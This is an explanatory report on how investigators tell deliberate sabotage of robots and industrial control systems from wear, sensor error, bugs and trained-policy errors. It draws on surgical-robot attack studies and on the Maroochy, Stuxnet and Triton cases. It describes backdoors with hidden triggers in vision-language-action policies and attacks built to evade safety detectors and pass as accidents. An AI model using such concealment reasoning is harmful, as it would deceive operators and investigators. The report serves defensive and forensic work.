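# Telling sabotage from ordinary malfunction in robots

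## How robots work and how they ordinarily fail

Robot sabotage is deliberate interference that makes a robot stop, damage what it handles or move unsafely. Robots also fail without sabotage: gears wear, sensors lose their calibration, programmers make mistakes, and software that learned from examples makes errors in unfamiliar scenes. A saboteur can choose a change whose effects resemble one of these ordinary failures. Investigators, and people deciding whether a newly delivered robot is safe to accept, need records, measurements and tests to tell the causes apart. They also need to know how a healthy robot works and how it usually fails.

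Suppose a factory has a robot arm that picks metal parts off a conveyor and places them in a tray. It has six joints, a camera near the wrist and a gripper with two fingers. For eight months it dropped perhaps one part in five hundred. Since last week it has dropped about one in twenty, and no alarm has gone off. That same week, a technician installed a software update, someone replaced the lamp over the conveyor, and a contractor serviced the arm.

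The missing alarm is not so strange, because a fault can be too small to trigger a robot's safety system. In *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications*, Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues (2023) recorded a very similar arm moving cans from a conveyor with a suction gripper. They deliberately induced twelve kinds of anomaly, including axis wear and gripping errors, and kept them too slight to trigger the arm's built-in safety system, which interrupts work only when the deviation is large.

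### One command through the arm

The arm repeats a sense-decide-act loop many times during a single pick. The camera takes a picture of the conveyor, and an encoder in each joint measures how far the joint has turned. These readings go to the policy, the program that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers can write a policy by hand as a fixed list of positions, but the factory arm uses a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations. It is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the part in the tray") and outputs robot movements. One complete attempt at the task, whether or not it succeeds, is called a rollout.

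The policy outputs a movement of the hand. A second program, the controller, converts it into a target angle, speed and torque (turning force) for every joint and sends current to the motors. A motor turns fast but with little force, so a gearbox between the motor and the joint reduces the speed and increases the torque. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026), in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, worked with a gearbox of the size used at the base of a heavy industrial arm; its motor turns 185 times for each turn of the joint. Most robot gearboxes are cycloidal drives, in which a lobed disc rolls inside a ring of pins. *Fault Diagnosing of Cycloidal Gear Reducer Using Statistical Features of Vibration Signal* reports that they are used in around 75% of industrial robot joints, and that harmonic drives, which have a thin toothed cup that flexes as it turns, are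 used in about 20%, mainly in the wrist. As the motors turn the joints, the fingers close on the part, the arm lifts it and swings over the tray, and the fingers let go.

Encoders measure the new angles, the controller compares them with the targets and corrects the currents, and the camera takes its next picture. Much of this data can be recorded. Brockmann and colleagues logged 130 signals 500 times a second, including the controller's target values and the measured ones, without adding any sensors.

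Since the quantities in the loop depend on one another, an engineer can calculate what a sensor should report. Kukreja (2023), in *Model-Based Sensor Diagnostics for Robotic Manipulators*, does this for a single joint, from the motor's voltage and current through the gearbox to the output encoder. For instance, the motor's angle divided by the gear ratio should match the output angle except for a small twist under load. The difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the healthy robot predicts is called a residual. A residual is never exactly zero, because models are imperfect and sensors are noisy, so engineers smooth it and set a threshold above which they treat it as a sign of trouble.

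### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "the robot has a fault" can mean that it dropped something or that a bearing has worn out. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish the two in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is the event in which a system departs from correct service, and a fault is the underlying cause. They call the intermediate stage an error, a wrong internal state that may or may not lead to a failure. For example, an encoder knocked out of position (the fault) gives the controller a wrong angle (the error), the fingers close two millimetres off centre, and the part slips out (the failure). With a lighter part, the grip might have held, and the same fault and error would not have led to a failure.

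The chain can also repeat at different scales, because the failure of one component acts as a fault in whatever depends on it. An investigator can therefore trace a dropped part back to the grip, then to the joint and then to the encoder, asking at each step what caused the failure. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", a usefully cautious wording because people infer faults from the failures they witness. *RoboVAD* (2026), a collection of 1,078 video recordings of robots attempting tasks such as moving and stacking cubes, defines an anomaly as any observable deviation from the intended interaction. Such a label can mark when a part falls without establishing what made it fall.

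The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues classes faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether they arose during development or use, whether they are in hardware or software, and whether nature or a person caused them. If every combination were possible, there would be 256 classes, but Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely ones. Whether the person had a malicious objective is one viewpoint, and whether the person acted deliberately is another. An engineer who removes a check because it slows the line has acted deliberately, and may have caused a fault, without wanting any harm. Proof that someone made a change on purpose is therefore not proof of sabotage, which means introducing a fault in order to cause harm.

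Faults can also lie dormant until an input or condition, which the taxonomy calls an activation pattern, activates them. The taxonomy's malicious examples include the logic bomb, code that does nothing harmful until a set condition is met. The counterpart in a trained policy is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be an object in view, a word in the instruction, a pose of the arm or a sequence of actions. Dormancy alone is not a reason to suspect sabotage because, according to Avižienis and colleagues, most internal faults, including innocent ones, alternate between dormant and active.

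### Worn parts and bad sensors

The parts of a robot arm that fail most often are the motors, gearboxes and joint bearings, according to Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Fault Types and Diagnostic Methods of Manipulator Robots*. Frequent speed changes, high torque and long running wear down the gears. In a harmonic drive, a thin bearing bends with every turn. A fault in that bearing makes motion less accurate and creates a risk of sudden shutdown, according to *Multi-Channel Vibration Signal Analysis for Flexible Bearing Fault Diagnosis*. In the factory, a worn wrist gearbox would bring the fingers down slightly to one side of where they should close.

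Wear usually grows over months and changes the friction in the joint, which a technician can estimate from the motor's current and position. But friction changes for other reasons too, so an arm that seems stiff may be cold rather than worn. Bauer and colleagues cite a change of 40% to 60% in the friction parameters for a temperature difference of 50 K, and standard industrial robots, they note, have no temperature sensor in the gearbox. Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014), in *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, ran accelerated wear tests and found that uncertainty about temperature and load had a larger effect on friction than wear did.

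Early wear is easier to look for in a joint's friction at low speed, where temperature has less effect. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed this temperature pattern in *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics* by measuring friction at fifteen speeds as an arm warmed up over more than a day. They then hung weights on the arm to imitate wear, reasoning that both change the contact between the gear surfaces. On one joint, their measure of distance from the healthy state stayed between 3.1 and 3.9 with no weight, under an alarm limit of 4, and rose above 23 with two kilograms. On a wrist joint, the same method could not distinguish two kilograms from no weight. Because the weights only imitated wear, the results show that the method can detect a similar change but leave open how early it would detect a real worn gear.

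Wear is located in a particular piece of metal, and this property is more dependable than the amount of wear. Restarting the robot or reinstalling old software does not remove the wear, and if a technician moves the gearbox to another arm, the wear goes with it.

Zhang and colleagues describe sensors going wrong after temperature changes, mechanical shocks and electrical interference. The error can be a bias (a constant offset), a drift (a growing offset), noise (random scatter), a dropout (missing readings) or a reading stuck at one value. Impossible values are easy to catch, but Kukreja is concerned with readings that are wrong and still plausible. A second sensor exposes many of these by disagreeing with the first, but it costs money and may be wrong at the same moment. In Kukreja's simulation of one joint, a biased torque sensor and a stuck one each pushed the residual past its threshold.

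That result covers two faults in a simulated joint. More importantly for this report, Kukreja adds that damage to the arm can produce the same disagreement while every sensor works properly. The residual indicates a fault somewhere in a group of linked components. Finding the faulty component is a further step called fault isolation. This can be hard even when the cause is innocent, because a slowly drifting encoder and a slowly wearing gearbox both produce a positioning error that grows week by week.

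### Software bugs and policy errors

A control bug is a mistake in the controller or in the programs around it. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which software modules exchange messages. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 364 bugs that arose where modules, hardware and surroundings interact, and analysed 121 of them closely. They could affect every core function of a robot, including receiving a task, perception, planning and carrying the task out. Developers found it hard to manage settings and the timing of messages between modules, among other things.

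A bug usually causes the same failure each time the same software version receives the same inputs. Avižienis and colleagues call faults that behave this way "solid". They also describe faults that people introduce while changing a configuration, for instance when installing a new software version. Because identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, a bad update should cause problems in every robot in a fleet that meets the same conditions. This is an inference from how software is copied and is not based on a survey of fleets.

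Software faults can also cause failures that are hard to reproduce. Most of the faults that remain in large, complex software appear only under a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. Avižienis and colleagues call these faults elusive. They group them with brief hardware disturbances as intermittent faults because the effects are so similar. If an engineer repeats a failed pick ten times and it succeeds every time, a bug could still have caused the original failure.

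A trained policy can fail even when no part is broken and the programming has no mistakes. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports success rates of 95.4% and 94.0% for two VLA models, or roughly one failure in twenty attempts. The factory arm now drops parts at about that rate. The rate would be unremarkable for a policy of this type, but the increase from one in five hundred needs explaining.

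A change in the scene could explain why the factory's arm drops parts. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), altered lighting and background shifted the gripper's approach sideways and in depth, and the grasp failed. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that reached for a bowl in dim light, took hold of it and knocked it down beside the plate. But policies differ a great deal in which changes make them fail. Both *Leap-VLA* and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that alters simulated scenes in controlled ways. The *Leap-VLA* policy scored 53.5% under extreme lighting. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* lost only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, but fell by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved. Because general experience can't show whether a new lamp would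 make the factory's arm drop parts, someone has to test its policy under that lamp.

Faults elsewhere in a robot can also make its policy fail. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that small errors in motor calibration, irregular communication and motor delays caused large downstream failures in its baseline policies. A minor hardware fault can therefore look like a fault in the policy itself. Normal behaviour also varies more under a trained policy, which makes slight faults harder to spot. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), the variance in duration was 3.4 across twenty normal runs of an arm with a trained policy, against 0.1 across 140 runs of a conventionally controlled arm on a different and shorter task.

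| Ordinary cause | Trace it usually leaves | What can confuse the picture | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | Grows slowly, varies with load and temperature, stays with the part | A cold gearbox or a heavier load can change friction more than wear does | Zhou and colleagues; Bittencourt and Axelsson |
| Sensor error | Bias, drift, noise, dropout or a stuck value; disagreement with a second sensor | Damage elsewhere in the joint can cause the same disagreement | Kukreja; Zhang and colleagues |
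| Control bug | Recurs with the same inputs and software version, often across a fleet after an update | Bugs that need rare conditions resemble passing hardware disturbances | Avižienis and colleagues; *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* |
| Trained policy's error | Occurs at some rate and depends on the scene: light, camera position, layout | A small motor or calibration fault can set it off | *Where Success Breaks*; *RobustVLA* |

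### Five explanations for one dropped part

Every fault in the table could explain what happened in the factory. The wrist gearbox may have worn until the fingers began to close on the edge of the part, where a small further change in position turns an adequate grip into a poor one, so months of slow wear could end in a sudden rise in drops. The contractor may have bumped an encoder during the service, leaving a constant offset. The update may contain a timing mistake that opens the fingers early when two messages arrive close together. The new lamp may cast a reflection on the metal that causes the policy to place the hand slightly too far left.

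Two of these explanations may be true at once. Zhang and colleagues consider compound faults, in which several components go wrong and affect each other, the most common kind in real working conditions. A slightly worn gearbox might have gone unnoticed for another year if the lamp had not changed.

Sabotage could explain the drops equally well. An altered calibration value would give the same constant offset as the bumped encoder. A malicious change in the controller would cause failures that recur with the software version, as a bug does. A backdoor whose trigger appeared in one pick out of twenty would look like a policy that struggles with certain scenes. In each case the camera would record a part slipping from the fingers on its way to the tray. The date doesn't help much either, because the update, the new lamp and the contractor's visit all fall in the week when the drops began.

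## Why an attacker would make sabotage look like a breakdown

If a saboteur wrecked a factory's robot arm outright, the factory would have good reason to ask who did it. Someone would check recent contractor visits and software updates, and the saboteur might not get a second chance. If the arm only starts dropping parts, a technician replaces a gearbox or recalibrates an encoder and puts the arm back to work. Nobody looks for an intruder, so the harm can happen again.

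A planted fault is one that someone introduced on purpose. Fault mimicry is making its effects resemble those of an ordinary fault, which helps the attacker only if the owner responds differently to an apparent accident than to an attack.

Owners seem to respond differently to a suspected attack than to a fault. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 engineers and researchers about industrial control systems (ICS), the computers that run plants such as steelworks and water treatment works. Eighteen had no measure for telling an attack from a fault. Those in production said they treat an anomaly as a maintenance job. They keep the process running, and if the fault is serious they fit spare parts or switch to a backup line. A suspected attack can shut a plant for hours, which gives owners a reason to prefer to explain an anomaly as a fault.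 One interviewee pointed out that forensic work may not happen if nobody thinks there was an attack. The sample is small and didn't focus on robots, but a factory with one unreliable robot arm probably has even less reason to call in a forensic team.

### Two studies of a surgical robot

In two studies, the stated goal of the attack is to look like an ordinary malfunction. Both used the RAVEN II, a research robot for remote surgery. The surgeon moves hand controls at a console, and two cable-driven arms follow the movements.

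In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues tampered with a surgical robot's commands and recorded what its arms did. The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and the robot went into unwanted emergency stops. In a few cases a jump broke the robot's cables. Alemzadeh and colleagues argue that such events are hard to distinguish from accidental failures, which is why an attacker would not simply disable the robot. They add that widespread attacks of this kind could disrupt surgical facilities and have financial or legal consequences.

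They support the resemblance between attacks and malfunctions with accident records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In several incidents, mechanical or electrical malfunctions or human errors made surgical instruments move unexpectedly, tearing tissue and causing bleeding and injuries. An attack could cause the same movements and injuries, but an investigator could also examine the robot's logs, software and motors.

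The same study includes a defence, a detector that uses a model of the arm's dynamics (how its motors and joints respond to a command) to predict each command's effect before the robot carries it out. On surgeons' advice, Alemzadeh and colleagues treated a jump of more than one millimetre within one or two milliseconds as unsafe. They set the detector's limits from 600 fault-free runs of the model. To reduce false alarms, the detector raises an alert only when motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed are all abnormal. The system can then block the command or stop the robot.

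Alemzadeh and colleagues tested the detector in 3,286 simulated runs of two kinds of attack, one on the surgeon's inputs and one on the motor commands. Its accuracy was 88% and 92%, slightly higher than the 84.6% and 90.7% of the robot's existing safety checks. It caught many more of the dangerous cases, 89.8% and 99.8% against 53.3% and 81.0%, but it also gave more false alarms, about 12% for both attacks against 7.7% and 4.6%. The detector could protect a patient from a sudden jump, but its alert does not show whether anyone intended the jump, because a software bug that commanded the same movement would also set it off.

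In *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2019) designed attacks that would look like accidents. They interfered with the RAVEN II's force feedback, which makes the surgeon's hand control resist when an instrument touches a surface. The software calculates this resistance from a depth camera, which records how far away each point in the scene is. One attack removed most of the points from the depth picture, another shifted the picture sideways, and a third moved the reference point for measuring distances. An observer could mistake these changes for data lost in transmission, corrupted data, a sensor glitch or a software bug. In the simulations, the instrument went through surfaces that the feedback should have kept it out of. Chung and colleagues argue that an administrator who saw only these effects would probably treat the attack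 as an accident.

The demonstration is weaker than the argument. In the attack that removed points, Chung and colleagues deleted 90% of the depth picture, an amount they call unrealistically large and chose to make the effect easy to see. They say that a well-chosen rate of loss could pass for natural noise and still do critical damage, but the result they present is the extreme case. When they shifted the picture, the colours no longer matched the shapes, which would have given an attentive surgeon a clue. They also concede that ordinary data checks, if the robot had any, might have caught the corruption.

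Chung and colleagues' defence detects a trace of the intrusion instead of a dangerous movement. The attack they studied makes two software modules use the same name, which triggers a shutdown message. When a safety module detects that message, it cuts off the module that publishes the joint positions and can return the robot to a safe position. They expect few false alarms because such conflicts are rare. Unlike a sudden jump, a name conflict can't come from a worn bearing, so it helps identify the cause. But a careless programmer could create the same conflict, and an intruder using another method might not leave this trace.

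### Whether people would be deceived

The claim about administrators is a prediction, because neither study tested whether real investigators would mistake sabotage for a breakdown. No hospital engineer examined a failed RAVEN II to determine the cause.

The closest experiment, *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021), placed 20 intensive care nurses on a simulated hospital ward. The nurses had been told that the study was about improving workflows. One after another, patient monitors began to show dangerously low blood pressure, although the patients, played by actors, seemed well. Twelve of the 20 nurses eventually stopped trusting the monitors. Ten of those twelve planned to call technical support, and the other two kept looking for the error themselves. Most of the nurses who had doubts spoke of a technical problem or a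 measurement error, and only one wondered aloud whether somebody was "messing with us".

This result supports part of the prediction, because the nurses mostly considered a technical explanation first. But all except one had received hints from a colleague briefed by the researchers, so nurses on their own might have noticed less. The experiment also ended before any technician could look at the monitors, so it shows how people at the bedside interpret a strange reading in the first few minutes, but not what a specialist would conclude after a day with the equipment.

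People on the spot may not see finding the cause as their job. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, gave a crew of two operators a simulated control room in which some indicators falsely showed normal conditions. The operators noticed that something was wrong with the indicators, and after one scenario they joked that "it could be a cyber-attack". They explained that their job was to follow procedures, and the plant stayed safe in every scenario. A separate team diagnoses the problem once the plant is stable. One crew can't show how operators generally behave, but the same division of work could matter with a robot. By the time someone asks why a robot arm failed, an operator may have restarted it and a technician may have thrown away the old part.

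### Three kinds of stealth

Researchers call an attack stealthy in at least three different situations, and each needs different evidence to expose it.

| Kind of stealth | What people see | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Apparently normal operation while the harm goes on | False readings that hide damage to a machine | A measurement independent of the false readings |
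| Misread cause | A failure or an alarm that people blame on wear, a sensor or a bug | A RAVEN II halt that looks like a malfunction | Evidence that separates the possible causes |
| Dormancy | Normal operation, because the fault has no effect yet | A backdoor whose trigger has not appeared | Inspection of the software, or a test that happens to include the trigger |

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, is the usual example of an attack that raises no alarm. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes how it replayed normal data so that operators kept trusting their displays. Ahmed and colleagues give an example of an attack whose cause could be misread. On a water distribution test bed, they compared pressure readings from a deliberate leak with those from an ordinary fault that resembled a leak, and a statistical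 detector could not tell the two apart. It could raise an alarm in both cases but could not identify the cause.

Attackers use fault mimicry mainly to make people misread the cause of a failure. They can combine it with other kinds of concealment. The attack by Chung and colleagues, for example, was prepared in a way meant to escape security monitors, had no physical effect until a chosen moment, and was then supposed to cause a failure that looked like an accident.

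Separating them also makes it easier to judge a defence. The dynamics model recognises dangerous movements with 90% accuracy, so it helps when a robot would otherwise raise no alarm. The engineer still has to find the cause after an alert, and the model can't detect a dormant fault because the fault isn't yet causing dangerous movement.

### What the disguise costs

Making sabotage look like a breakdown limits how much damage an attacker can do, because the planted fault's effects, including those on sensor readings, have to be ones that some ordinary fault could also produce. Wear in a wrist gearbox can explain fingers that close two millimetres off centre, but it can't easily explain an arm that swings at full speed into a fence.

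In the RAVEN II experiments, the robot's controller corrected small, brief disturbances before they changed the arm's position. Larger and longer ones were more likely to cause a dangerous jump, but the safety checks were also more likely to catch them. An attacker who tried to do more harm was therefore more likely to be detected. Harm is easier to pass off as a malfunction if the machine has a history of similar accidents. Surgical robots have injured patients by accident, so even a serious injury might not look suspicious. The factory's arm has only ever dropped parts, so a smashed conveyor would look unusual.

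The failures must also happen at a believable rate. Chung and colleagues note that frequent and mostly unsuccessful attempts could alert an administrator to the malicious intent. Even a small increase in failures can become visible within a month. Suppose the factory's arm makes 2,000 picks a day. At its old rate of one drop in 500, it would drop four parts on an average day. If the drops are independent, the daily count typically varies by about two (the square root of four), so a planted fault that caused two extra drops a day would be hard to see in a single day's count. Over 30 days, though, the expected total is 120 and the typical variation is about 11, so the 60 extra drops would be more than five times the usual variation.

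At its current rate of one in twenty, the arm would drop 100 objects a day, which nobody could miss. A saboteur can avoid notice for longer with a lower rate, but only while nobody adds up the drops. Even a clear increase shows only that something has changed, since a worn gearbox would also cause more drops.

Frequent failures can also lead people to stop using the equipment, whatever they think the cause is. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) had 30 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the collision avoidance system gave false warnings. Twenty-six reduced its alert level, after an average of 4.5 false instructions to change course, and eleven of the 30 eventually switched it to standby. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyberattacks, so it can't show whether they would otherwise have blamed a malfunction. An attacker who wanted the system off would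 have succeeded, but one who wanted a robot to keep spoiling parts for months would lose the opportunity if people stopped using it.

The attacker's hardest task is probably to make the sabotage survive repair while still looking like a breakdown. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the unwanted halt they caused in a surgical robot could return after every restart, which would in practice leave the surgical team without it. Recurrence makes the sabotage more damaging, but it also gives an investigator evidence. If a technician replaces the gearbox and the arm still drops parts, wear in the old gearbox can't be the whole explanation. If the drops stop for good, the sabotage still passes for a breakdown, but it does no further harm.

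One failed repair is weak evidence of sabotage, because the technician may have replaced the wrong part or two components may have been faulty at once. Several failed repairs in a row, each of which should have worked, are harder to explain by wear, although a software bug would also persist through them. A week without problems after a repair doesn't rule out sabotage or malfunction, because a planted fault may be dormant and an ordinary intermittent fault may not have recurred yet.

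Ahmed and colleagues suggest a simpler test based on how long an anomaly lasts, since faults are usually random, abrupt and brief, while an attacker needs longer to do substantial damage. That may hold for some sensors in a water plant, but it would mislead someone investigating a robot. A gear can wear for months, and an attacker can injure a patient in milliseconds with a single badly timed movement.

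### Attackers who want to be noticed

Because of these drawbacks, disguise is not always the better choice, and for some aims it would defeat the purpose. An extortionist needs the victim to believe that someone caused the failure and can end it. If a factory thinks its gearbox has worn out, it will replace the gearbox instead of paying a ransom. Willing and colleagues mention the September 2020 ransomware attack on the university hospital in Düsseldorf, which led to a breakdown of emergency care. Ransomware makes systems unusable until the victim pays, so the attackers have to make themselves known.

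Intimidation also depends on people knowing about the attack. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* contrasts Stuxnet with a campaign by the hacking group Cyber Av3ngers, which defaced control screens, apparently to cause panic and helplessness. Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction among possible attackers of aircraft systems. Activists want publicity for their cause and terrorists want to spread fear, while states are likely to worry about being identified as responsible.

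A state with that worry may accept that everyone knows about the attack as long as nobody can prove who carried it out, so it doesn't necessarily need its sabotage to look like an accident. Making it look like one would hide both the attack and the attacker, but it would also limit how much damage the state could do and how often.

Disguising sabotage is most useful when the harm has to continue or the attacker wants someone else to be blamed. A competitor who wanted a manufacturer's robots to seem unreliable would need customers to see breakdowns, because an obvious attack would make the manufacturer look like a victim. The financial and legal damage that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe could arise in the same way, if a hospital were held responsible for injuries that seemed to be its own fault.

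The absence of a ransom demand makes extortion less likely, but it does little to help the factory tell an ordinary fault from disguised sabotage, since neither would come with a demand. The factory would also need to check any public claim of responsibility, because a group that wants attention could take credit for a gearbox that wore out by itself.

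## Sabotage that operators took for a breakdown

In four well-known cases outside the laboratory, engineers have had to explain failures in a sewage network, a uranium enrichment plant, a refinery and a fleet of trains. None of these is a robot, but all are computer-controlled and their failures could have had ordinary causes. The train case is disputed because the manufacturer denies the accusation of sabotage.

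### The Maroochy pumping stations

Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations. A small computer at each station used radio to receive commands from a central computer and send back alarms. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had just installed the system when it began to go wrong in late January 2000. Pumps didn't run when they should have, alarms didn't reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it.

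Mark Tripcony, the utility's operations coordinator, recalls that staff first suspected a neighbouring control system or poorly implemented software (Crawford, 2006, *Utility hack led to security overhaul*). Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge, later said that it was easier at first to blame installation errors (Abrams and Weiss, *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*). These were sensible guesses because the radio network was so new.

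The council brought Hunter Watertech back to reinstall the software and check the system, but the faults continued. Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022) explains that the engineers could see little of what was happening because nothing recorded the radio traffic. In early February, the engineers installed a program that logged every message.

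Mr Yager, a Hunter Watertech employee, saw from the log that pumping station 14 seemed to be sending the messages that corrupted the system. He went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed its identification number from 14 to 3, so any later message that carried the number 14 had to come from another device.

On 16 March, more malfunctions occurred, and Yager exchanged messages with a false station 14. He blocked it for a while, but the intruder briefly shut his computer out of the network and came back under the number 1. A buggy program might keep sending bad messages under the same number, but it is much less likely to adopt a new one after an engineer blocks the first. Idaho National Laboratory says the engineers confirmed a human cause that day, about seven weeks after the first faults.

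Tripcony remembers a different turning point, around 11 one night, when an engineer changing settings at the pumping stations saw someone changing them back. This went on for half an hour.

Even after the cause was known, a station overflowed on 26 March and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. On 23 April police stopped the car of Vitek Boden, who was already under surveillance. He had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project until he resigned in December 1999, and the council had then refused him a job. The car contained a laptop, a radio tuned to the network's frequencies and a pumping-station computer set to number 4, the number the intruder had used that evening. The laptop's startup and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks in Yager's log. The two records came from different machines, and Boden had no control over the log, so their agreement was much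 stronger evidence than either record alone.

At his trial, Boden argued that system malfunctions or mistakes by council employees could have caused some of the messages. He pointed to three identical messages sent on one day from the numbers 000, 099 and 004. The prosecution attributed only the one from 004 to him, and two engineers said that people trying to repair the damage had sent the other two. Their explanation is plausible, and it shows how repairs can confuse an investigation. Resetting a robot's calibration after a failure also changes its settings, and if nobody records who did it, an investigator could mistake the repair for sabotage.

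The jury convicted Boden on 30 counts, and he received two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss write that his appeal was rejected in March 2002, but the case history in Queensland Judgments shows that the Court of Appeal decided it on 10 May 2002 and set aside six of the convictions. The High Court of Australia refused him a further appeal in June 2003. One issue in the 2002 appeal was whether the evidence could support the jury's verdicts. Strong evidence that someone is attacking a system does not prove that they caused every fault in it.

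The faults after the arrest illustrate this difficulty. Abrams and Weiss report evidence that the problems linked to the attack stopped when police arrested Boden. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day before late January, and that the number didn't return to normal until October. Both can be true if the intrusions stopped at once but left damage behind. An investigator who expected the arrest to end every fault would have drawn the wrong conclusion in May.

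The mistaken diagnosis also had legal consequences. According to Crawford, the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute the utility, which had to tell the authorities that it believed it was the victim of an attack.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

At Natanz, in Iran, thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Stuxnet hid its sabotage by displaying normal readings, so the operators would have seen centrifuges break too often while the plant appeared to be running correctly.

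The cause that engineers blamed for Stuxnet's damage is less certain than at Maroochy, because they have given no detailed public account. The best evidence concerns what the attackers wanted them to believe. Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, analysed the malware in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), he writes that the damage was meant to look like "reliability problems". He estimates, without access to the people who built Stuxnet, that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

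Ordinary malfunction would have been an easy explanation to accept, because Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges and could replace a broken machine without first finding out why it broke.

Langner's argument rests partly on damage the attackers could have done but didn't. An early version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Enough pressure to turn the gas solid would have destroyed hundreds of machines at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily from the wreckage. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes his conclusion that the attackers more probably wanted to strain the rotors so that they broke early, but not necessarily during the attack.

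If he is right, the delay made the diagnosis much harder. An engineer who examined the hour when a rotor broke might have found nothing unusual, because the damage had been done earlier. Similarly, if someone had overloaded the factory arm's wrist gearbox in March, it might fail in June with worn gear teeth. A technician would correctly diagnose wear but would not know why it had happened so fast.

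The evidence that the centrifuge failures were sabotage came from outside the plant. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found the malware on a customer's computers in Iran, and other analysts later worked out that it targeted centrifuge equipment. Nobody has publicly established when the first sabotaged centrifuge broke, so it is unknown how long the engineers had been replacing machines for the wrong reason. Langner told Dark Reading that the early version would never have been detected if the attackers had been more careful.

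### The first Triton shutdown

Petro Rabigh is a large refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Its Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were safety computers that could shut down equipment in dangerous conditions, such as a release of poisonous gas. In June 2017 one of them tripped and the refinery stopped. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) dates this to 2 June, a Friday, but E&E News places it on a Saturday.

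The manufacturer's engineers came to inspect the controller. Rhysider reports in an episode of the podcast *Darknet Diaries* that they found nothing wrong with it. Idaho National Laboratory reports that they attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure and that the refinery restarted after seven days. The attackers, who had been in the company's network since at least May, then had another two months to test their programs.

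At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six of the controllers tripped and the plant shut down again. Each controller has redundant processors that should all run the same program, and a check had found that the programs no longer matched. Mechanical trouble is less likely to explain six simultaneous failures than one, although a bad software update could also affect six controllers at once.

This time the staff found logs showing that someone had sent unapproved changes to the controllers from a computer in the operations room, which had an unauthorised remote connection open. Even with this evidence, the first diagnosis persisted. When the plant asked for outside help, Julian Gutmanis, who investigates attacks on industrial systems, was told only that it was having "mechanical problems" and wanted a security analyst on the call to make sure that nothing was wrong. Nobody told him about the shutdown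 in June.

Gutmanis told Rhysider that his team compared the program running on the controllers with the engineers' own copy and found differences in the inputs and outputs that could shut the plant down. The comparison proved that the program had been changed, but not by whom. Gutmanis hardly considered a remote attacker. The team first suspected an insider or a contractor, since several vendors were working on the site.

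His colleague Naser Aldossary then noticed a folder named after HP, the printer manufacturer, on one of the engineering computers. He asked the plant's engineer whether the plant had any HP printers, and it had none. The team also had the firewall logs, which recorded both failed and successful connections. Files had appeared on the engineering computer at the same times as connections from outside the company. The investigators knew exactly when the controllers had tripped, so they could concentrate on the hours before.

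They had copied the computer's contents as soon as they identified it. When they looked again later, someone had deleted the attackers' tools.

Each controller at the plant has a physical key that must be in a particular position before anyone can change its program, and staff had left the keys of all six in that position. The operators saw an alert about it every day and cleared it. Rhysider attributes the key positions to bad habits, though an investigator could easily have taken them as a sign of an accomplice inside the plant.

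Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs of the intrusion that staff could have observed before August, and judged 14 of them relatively easy to notice. It estimates that staff could have understood the attack in less than ten days if they had identified these signs earlier. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the analysts already knew which signs mattered, while the operators had to pick them out among alerts they cleared every day.

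Triton also differs from Stuxnet in that the attackers don't seem to have wanted either shutdown. A press article reposted by InfoSec News attributes the June shutdown to a flaw in the attackers' code that triggered a response from the safety system. The people who examined the controller came up with the explanation of mechanical failure themselves, although the attackers weren't imitating one. Sabotage can therefore pass for a breakdown even when the saboteur hasn't tried to disguise it.

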